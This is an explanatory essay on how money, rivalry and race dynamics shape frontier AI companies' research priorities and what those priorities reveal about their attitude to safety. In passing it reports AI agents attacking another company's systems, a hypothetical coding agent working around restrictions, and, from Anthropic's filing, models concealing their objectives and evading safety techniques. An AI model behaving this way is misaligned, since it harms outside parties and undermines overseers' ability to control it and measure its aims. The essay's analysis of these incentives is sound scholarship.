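# The incentives of frontier AI developers, and what their research priorities show about their attitude to safety

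## What does it mean to judge an AI company's attitude to safety by what it builds?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, and that Elon Musk of xAI has been just as vocal. All of these companies still keep making their models more capable, so many observers conclude that the warnings are insincere.

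Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The company says that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The company spends most of its effort on making AI more capable.
3. A company that believed AI could cause a catastrophe, and cared, would not spend its effort that way.
4. Therefore the company does not mean what it says.

People who make this argument often don't state the third premise, although most of the disagreement is about it. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to stating it in *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their own warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.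 Because he condemns the companies either way, he does not need to settle what they believe.

Other critics do try to settle whether AI developers believe their own warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after the essay was published. The article finds the remedies Amodei proposes reasonable but modest, and "not the response of someone who genuinely believes" that AI may destabilise civilisation within a year or two. It infers what Amodei believes from what he proposes and what his company does.

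Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from how a company regards safety. The digital rights group Fight for the Future distrusts AI executives but accepts that AI is dangerous, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The case for worry does not depend on the companies' word. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

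### The companies and what they owe to whom

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must serve. Directors of an ordinary American corporation answer chiefly to its shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Musk's offer in 2022, because it was so far above what the company was worth, regardless of what they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

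Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

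OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. The foundation held 26% of the shares when the change took effect, and a committee of its board oversees safety and security. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but stresses that directors still may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety.

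The other three companies have no such arrangement at the top. Google DeepMind is a division of Google. Meta, which owns Facebook, is a conventional listed corporation that develops AI in-house. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

A public benefit charter allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it is weak evidence that they will. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

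### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is meant to make models able to do more. It includes training larger models and letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits the second technique with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a model pursues goals that nobody intended.

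Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including unreliable behaviour and loss of human control) and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Companies' own safety research mainly addresses the first two. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Both the tests and the safeguards came from safety research.

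These definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which an outsider usually has to guess. If a method makes a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software by itself) follow instructions more faithfully, it improves the product and also makes the agent less likely to do something nobody asked for. One company could honestly classify work on such a method as safety research, and another could honestly classify it as product development.

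Observers try to infer a company's attitude to safety from its research priorities. By priorities they mean where the company puts its scarce researchers, computing power and management attention, rather than what it says matters.

### Three things inside one attitude

"Attitude to safety" covers at least three things. The first is how dangerous the company thinks its work is. The second is how much that danger matters to it compared with its other aims, such as growth, prestige or curing diseases. The third is what it would give up, in revenue, time or its lead over rivals, to reduce the danger. The second and third usually go together, but a company might care a great deal about the danger and still sacrifice nothing, because it thinks a sacrifice made alone would not make AI any safer.

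Suppose a company's testers report that its new coding agent sometimes works around restrictions, and the company releases it on schedule anyway. The managers may think serious harm is unlikely, or they may think it fairly likely but care more about growth. Or they may fear the harm and care about it, but be unwilling to lose two months of sales to a rival for what they expect to be a small gain in safety. An outsider can't tell from the release which of these explanations is true.

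Anthropic's critics find different faults with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that this concern was not enough to delay the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is hard to interpret, though, since any company selling shares has reason to sound like a normal business. By contrast, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that at many points the company gave up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

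The defenders have the better evidence on whether Amodei's fear is sincere. Alexander points to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligent AI, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. That is hard to explain as a scheme to sell shares in 2026. But it doesn't show how much weight he gives the fear now, against his interest in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

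Sincere belief is not always reassuring, either. Newport's earlier essay offered cynicism as one of two explanations for the warnings. His later *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport calls the behaviour behind the attack negligent. He allows that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have played a part, but says that the more he talks to people connected to these companies, the more he thinks a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives their irresponsible behaviour.

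### How far one action should move an estimate

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how much an action should change an observer's mind. It is the probability of the action if one hypothesis about the company is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The figures that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that 100 AI companies are safety-minded and 100 are indifferent to safety, so a company picked at random has a 50% chance of being safety-minded. Suppose also that 90% of the safety-minded companies and 95% of the indifferent ones would build a coding agent. Then 90 of the 185 companies that build one are safety-minded, which is about 49%, so an observer who sees a company build a coding agent learns almost nothing about its attitude to safety. The likelihood ratio is 90/95, or roughly 0.95, and a ratio close to 1 always means that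 the evidence is weak.

Suppose instead that the company accepts a costly delay to make a model safer, which 30% of safety-minded companies would do and only 5% of indifferent ones. Now 35 companies delay, and 30 of them are safety-minded. The estimate rises from 50% to about 86%, because the likelihood ratio is 6. The delay is informative even though most safety-minded companies don't accept one, because indifferent companies do so far less often. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

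An observer who sees both actions can combine them using odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.95 and then by 6 gives about 5.7 to 1, or 85%. (This assumes that, among companies with the same attitude, those that build the agent are neither more nor less likely to accept the delay.)

An observer's initial opinion matters too. Karpf remarks that a reader who already thinks Amodei is the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in his essays, and a reader who thinks he is a huckster will find more of the same. The arithmetic partly supports this. After the same costly delay, two observers should move in the same direction but still disagree, with one going from 10% to 40% and the other from 90% to 98%.

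Someone who accepts the third premise of the everyday argument thinks that safety-minded companies would hardly ever build powerful AI. If we lower the chance that a safety-minded company builds a coding agent from 90% to 5%, and keep the chance for an indifferent company at 95%, then learning that a company has built one lowers the probability that it is safety-minded from 50% to 5%. Amodei thinks nearly the opposite. He argues that a safety-minded company has good reason to build powerful AI, because the size of the risk depends on who builds it and how, and because a careful company can pull its competitors toward better practices. If he is right, the products are not evidence either way about whether a company cares about safety, because a company that wanted only money would build them too.

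### What can break the inference

Shared pressure is the most familiar problem. The New Republic doubts Amodei's sincerity, but it also argues that the companies could not stop even if they wanted to, because employees would defect, valuations would crater, investors would sue and China would carry on. Economists work out how strong such pressure is using race models, in which developers trade safety for speed because of the rewards for being first. Where the pressure is strong, nearly every company does the same thing whatever its attitude, so the likelihood ratio moves toward 1. But some companies are under less pressure than others. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which should give it more choice than a company about to run out of cash, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

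A company also cannot be faulted for neglecting research that nobody yet knew how to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Alexander quotes Amodei describing his work on a small safety team at OpenAI in 2017, so at least some safety research was possible well before 2023.

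Outsiders are also bad at measuring how much effort a company puts into safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them, which could mean 10% or 40%. Even a precise figure would depend on who classified the projects, since some serve both safety and capability. If observers misjudge the effort, their conclusions about the company's attitude rest on a false premise.

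What a safety-minded company would do in the developer's position also depends on the developer's beliefs about things other than the danger, such as whether rivals would take its place if it stopped, how soon powerful AI will arrive, and whether safety research needs access to the strongest models. Whether 90% or 5% is closer to correct therefore depends on these beliefs too. Outsiders know them mostly from the company's own statements, which are what is in dispute.

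Finally, the people in a company can disagree about safety. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a former public-interest lawyer named Page Hedley, who proposed to the executives that OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI labs. Hedley recalls, in an account Alexander takes from *The New Yorker*, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander describes a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, and says that Brockman usually won. Some philosophers hold that an organisation can be a group agent, with beliefs and aims beyond those of its members. If OpenAI was one in 2017, its attitude to safety was not simply that of Amodei or Brockman, and what it built partly reflected which faction had won.

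## How do money and rivals shape what a company researches?

In 2017 Greg Brockman wanted to know how OpenAI could raise more money. In 2026 he testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's growth. (Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models.) A company with bills of that size depends on investors and customers, and competes with its rivals for both. The stronger this pressure is, the harder it is to infer a company's attitude to safety from its research.

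### What compute costs and who pays for it

The best figures are for Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold each year and OpenAI's about threefold.

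AI developers use the same chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses.

Customers pay for a good deal of the companies' research. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). But costs have kept up with revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing power that the company bought on short-term contracts.

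Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, probably mostly because its shares had become more valuable and it had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Mowshowitz gives this explanation for the company's even larger loss in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs, but that can't be right if the operating loss, which already includes those costs, was only $567 million.

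Investors supply the rest of the money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed. CBS News reports that the listing raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised in June. Some investors are also suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing capacity from Amazon, which agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had told its investors that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic.

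Frontier developers now plan infrastructure that costs far more than they earn in profit. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the growth of AI compute.

### What investors expect in return

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its annualised revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), so buyers paid more than 18 times revenue. They paid this price because they expect the company to grow. A buyer who hopes to earn 10% a year for five years from a rising share price needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion by the end of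 2031.

The company's contracts have the same effect. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity and related infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's current revenue. According to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic tells investors in the filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. Anthropic adds that customers mostly pay for what they use, often without long-term contracts. Customers can therefore leave quickly if a rival releases a better model, but Anthropic must still pay for the computing capacity it has committed to buy.

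Anthropic's spending contracts give it a strong commercial reason to do capability research, whatever its managers believe about the danger. But Anthropic chose to sign them, and promising to spend hundreds of billions of dollars makes it much more expensive to slow down later. To understand the company's priorities, an observer should therefore look at what it knew when it signed, as well as the pressure it is under now.

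Shareholders have little formal power to give Anthropic orders. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, the trust has power over the board, and one class of shares, held mainly by what Anthropic calls its strategic business partners, has no votes. Investors can still sell their shares, or refuse to buy more when the company next needs money. Anthropic's cash reserves weaken that threat for now.

Anthropic also tells investors a lot about safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages in the company's filing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing,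 according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the length is weak evidence of concern about safety, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. The risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, runs to 50,400 words.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to automate AI research. In both cases, the company gives its rivals as the reason for going fast.

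### The first race model

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when that reason is a good one. In an early and influential model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

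A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the result is simple:

leader's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's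 capabilities.

In this model, each team takes risks because it does not want to lose and cannot make the others slow down, even though no team wants a disaster.

### An example with two firms

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how much an observer can learn from seeing a company race. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast.

- If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%.
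- If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm wins 80% of the time and the risk is 20%.
- If both are fast, each wins half the time and the risk is 30%.

A disaster destroys the prize, and each firm suffers a further loss, L, which depends on how bad the firm thinks a disaster would be.

payoff = chance of winning × chance of no disaster × 100 − risk of disaster × L

When both firms are careful, for example, each gets 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05L, or 47.5 − 0.05L. The table gives one firm's payoff in each case.

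| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 47.5 − 0.05L | 16 − 0.2L |
| **Firm is fast** | 64 − 0.2L | 35 − 0.3L |

Against a careful rival, a firm does better by going fast if 64 − 0.2L is greater than 47.5 − 0.05L, which means L is below 110. Against a fast rival, it does better by going fast if 35 − 0.3L is greater than 16 − 0.2L, which means L is below 190. So a firm always goes fast if L is below 110, is always careful if L is above 190, and does whatever its rival does if L is between 110 and 190.

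An observer who sees a firm going fast against a fast rival can conclude only that L is below about 190. The firm might not care about disaster at all, or it might weigh disaster considerably more heavily than winning. A firm that goes fast while its rival is being careful reveals more about its L, which must be below 110.

Two firms in the middle range can both end up fast, even though each would do better if both were careful. With L at 150, each firm gets 40 if both are careful and −10 if both are fast. But a firm that slows down alone gets −14, so neither wants to slow down first.

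The limit of 190 also depends on how much difference the firm thinks its own caution makes. In the example, a firm that slows down against a fast rival lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. If it believed it could only lower the risk to 29%, it would keep going fast unless L were above 2,080. A company might therefore race even if it thinks a disaster would be twenty times as bad as victory would be good, because it expects its own restraint to achieve little. It may be wrong about that, but it would then be misjudging its rivals rather than showing a lack of concern.

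L also reflects how much money a company could lose, not just its conscience. A firm with a profitable older business, such as Google with its search engine, has more to lose in a disaster than a start-up, so it might be more careful even if it cared only about money.

Whatever the value of L, both firms would rather both be careful than both be fast. A company's support for a rule that binds everyone is therefore poor evidence of how much it cares about safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes figures on its research, including how it divides its compute, and says it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on slowing down. A firm in the middle range would say this sincerely, but a firm with L below 110 could say it too, since it gains when its rivals are careful.

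### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies a race among any number of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three teach, the firms believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable and know that it could end in catastrophe. Each has limited resources, so whatever it spends on speed it cannot spend on safety.

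As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk is higher. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The two firms with L at 150 reason this way, and the same reasoning would explain why executives warn about AI while building it. The three economists also suggest that a company may ask for regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

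They are fairly hopeful about what one company can do. If a firm can convince its competitors that it is committed to moving slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the two-firm example, this works if the rival's L is between 110 and 190, but not if it is lower.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is less hopeful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, and the share for safety research is fixed at 5%. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance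 of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them have at stake.

In this model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Slowing down helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn.

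Gan then asks why companies would go so fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A company would pass up some of that reduction because it wants its reward sooner and ignores the harm its speed does to the other companies' stakes, but together these reasons would justify passing up only 0.0075. Gan concludes that the contest for the prize must explain the rest.

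However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, rather than from a study of real companies. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose to do so. The calculation shows that *if* companies race this hard despite this much danger, impatience is not enough to explain it. With different assumptions, the contest matters less. When the danger at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with more than 90% in the main case. When the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the companies choose to spend half their compute on capability research.

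The common rule is also more drastic than it may sound. Gan gives a formula for the arrival time T, in months, when companies spend a share x of their compute on capability research. With Gan's numbers it becomes:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

If companies halve the share from 50% to 25%, they arrive after 22.1 months, only about four months later, because compute keeps doubling every six months. They would have to cut the share to roughly 0.06% to stretch the period to 69 months, and no company could do this alone and expect to stay at the frontier.

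In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety research would reduce the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, so a company could devote a large share of its compute to safety and still be part of a very dangerous race.

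### When competition makes companies slower or safer

Competition does not always push companies to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release AI rather than how they research it. In its model, two firms have similar technologies that may turn out to be unsafe. Each can release in the first period and win a larger share of the market, or run private tests and decide in the second. If either firm releases early, everyone learns whether its product is safe, and the firm can withdraw the product if it is not.

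When private tests are very accurate, the firms would earn more in total by waiting, but each may release early to avoid falling behind. Economists call this a race to the bottom. When tests are poor and the two technologies are nearly alike, each firm would prefer the other to release first so that it can learn from the rival's experience. One or both may then hold back, even though their joint profits would be highest if both released.

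Firms rush when the technology is unlikely to be unsafe, wait for each other when that probability is higher, and stay out of the first period altogether when it is higher still, with or without competition. A larger advantage from being first makes a race more likely.

A delay is much weaker evidence of a company's attitude to safety if the company is waiting for a rival to discover the problems first, because an indifferent company would do the same. The last section's example treated a delay as a costly signal by assuming that few indifferent companies would accept one. An observer therefore needs to know what the company stood to gain by waiting.

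Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that invests in a safer chatbot lowers its own costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain comes from its competitors, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

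The developer at the top of the chain may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with each of them over the price, so it does not capture the work's full value. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety would raise investment, although a strict minimum might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy considers only accidents smaller than a catastrophe, and much of the apparent disagreement between the models comes from differences of this kind. An agency whose chatbot gives bad advice bears much of the harm itself, and can gain customers by doing better. In the kind of catastrophe Gan studies, the careful company suffers along with the careless one. Gan also leaves out income from customers during the race, so the companies in that model can't profit from being trusted. A real developer faces both situations.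 It has good commercial reasons to stop its coding agent from deleting a customer's files, but much weaker ones to reduce a small chance of losing control of a future model.

Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe product. This assumption fits a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not a model that people have already downloaded or a disaster that happens before anyone can react.

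### Rewarding what can be measured

Even without rivals, a company might neglect the kinds of safety that are hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks and pays a bonus for measured results on each. The worker minds the total amount of work but not how it is divided. If an hour on the first task earns a larger bonus than an hour on the second, the worker will spend every hour on the first. To get both tasks done, the employer has to make an hour on each task pay the same.

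If nobody can measure the second task, the employer cannot pay a bonus for it, and does better to pay a flat salary than a bonus for the first task alone. The employer then relies on the worker's willingness to do some of each. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is teaching. If schools pay teachers for test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests do not measure.

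Investors can see an AI company's revenue every quarter, and anyone can look up its models' scores on public tests, but nobody can see a catastrophe that did not happen. A company that reduces its yearly risk of disaster from 2% to 1% will most likely look the same at the end of the year as one that did nothing. Managers rewarded for revenue and test scores will tend to move researchers toward those goals, even if they would like more safety.

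The same thing can happen within safety research. Counting how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack is fairly easy, but finding out whether it is hiding its aims is much harder and may be getting harder still. Nolan reports that Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

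Holmström and Milgrom's result applies where two tasks compete for the same time and attention. When safety work also makes a product more useful, for example by making an agent follow instructions more faithfully, a reward for sales will encourage that work too. Their argument also suggests why trustees with no financial stake in the company might help. If rewards for profit are weaker at the top, people who care about safety have more freedom to act on it. But trustees do not make safety easier to measure, and they may not notice when managers neglect it.

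### Do only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

On a more pessimistic view, the motives of individual companies hardly matter, because the market will remove any company that puts safety first. The economist Armen Alchian argued more generally in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that profitable firms survive whatever their aims, so the survivors can look as if they had all been pursuing profit.

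If this is true of AI, it should affect an observer's starting estimate. Suppose again that there are 100 safety-minded companies and 100 indifferent ones, and that 30 of the first group and 60 of the second are still at the frontier after ten years. Before looking at what a surviving company has done, the observer should put the chance that it is safety-minded at 33% rather than 50%.

But AI companies have not had to maximise profit to survive. They have had to raise money, and investors have been willing to fund growth long before there was a profit. Google and Meta can also draw on their older businesses. By June 2026 Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded company, was ahead of OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The article credits Anthropic's early focus on business customers, but adds that the lead could be fleeting. This one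 success does not refute the selection argument, because Anthropic may have stayed ahead by giving up the forms of caution that put it at too great a disadvantage. Still, it is hard to argue that the market quickly drives out any company that talks a lot about safety and spends heavily on it.

Customers may give a company a reason to research safety. A bank or a hospital will pay for a model that keeps its data private and does what it is told. But customers pay to avoid harm to themselves, and sometimes they want fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. As Nolan reports, Anthropic warns investors that other customers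 may now delay purchases, decide against them, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Insurers could in principle reward safety by charging careful companies less. This works for losses that are common enough to estimate and small enough to pay. Anthropic warns in the filing that a catastrophe caused by AI may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry.

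Liability has a similar limit, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Choi and colleagues work out when a company with no competitors would choose the same release date as a government that cared about everyone:

(total harm − company's liability) ÷ company's liability = benefit to users ÷ company's profit

If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage, a court can take everything the company has and other people will still bear $8.5 trillion of the loss, about 5.7 times as much as the company loses. The company's interests then match society's only if users gain about 5.7 times as much from the product as the company does. If they gain only twice as much, the company will be too willing to release it early. For smaller accidents, a court can make the company pay for all the harm, so a company that cares only about money has good reason to prevent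 them.

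## Which capabilities have the companies put first, and why those?

OpenAI had $50 billion to spend on compute in 2026 but still had to turn projects down. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that it did not have enough compute even for those.

A company may put a capability first because it makes money, because researchers know how to build it, or because its leaders think it matters. Often all three reasons apply, and an observer can't tell which one decided the matter. Choices are most informative when the reasons conflict, as in OpenAI's decisions to close a popular video app and not to concentrate on mathematics.

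### Coding and agents

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Claude Code was earning $1 billion a year by November and $2.5 billion a year by the following February. InterCapital puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at 42% to 54%, compared with roughly 21% for OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits business demand for coding with much of Anthropic's revenue growth, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to an expected $10.9 billion in the second.

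OpenAI then moved in the same direction. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, a month earlier, but Axios describes the company as still playing catch-up with Anthropic. Money was probably a large part of the reason for the shift, since OpenAI was moving its people onto a rival's best-selling kind of product shortly before a possible share sale.

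Agents were also improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would take. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks. This trend gave developers reason to expect that more work on agents would succeed, whatever they thought of the dangers.

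### Why models improve fastest at work a computer can check

Much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a model makes ten attempts to fix a bug, and two pass the software's tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.2. A common form of the method compares each score with that average, then pushes the model toward each success with a strength of 0.8 and away from each failure with a strength of 0.2. If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

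Developers therefore need many problems of the right difficulty, with a quick and reliable way to score the answers. Programming offers both, because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. Mathematics is similar, since a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. Advice about a career or a marriage is much harder to score, because the results may take years to appear, and people who rate the advice straight away may prefer whatever sounds good.

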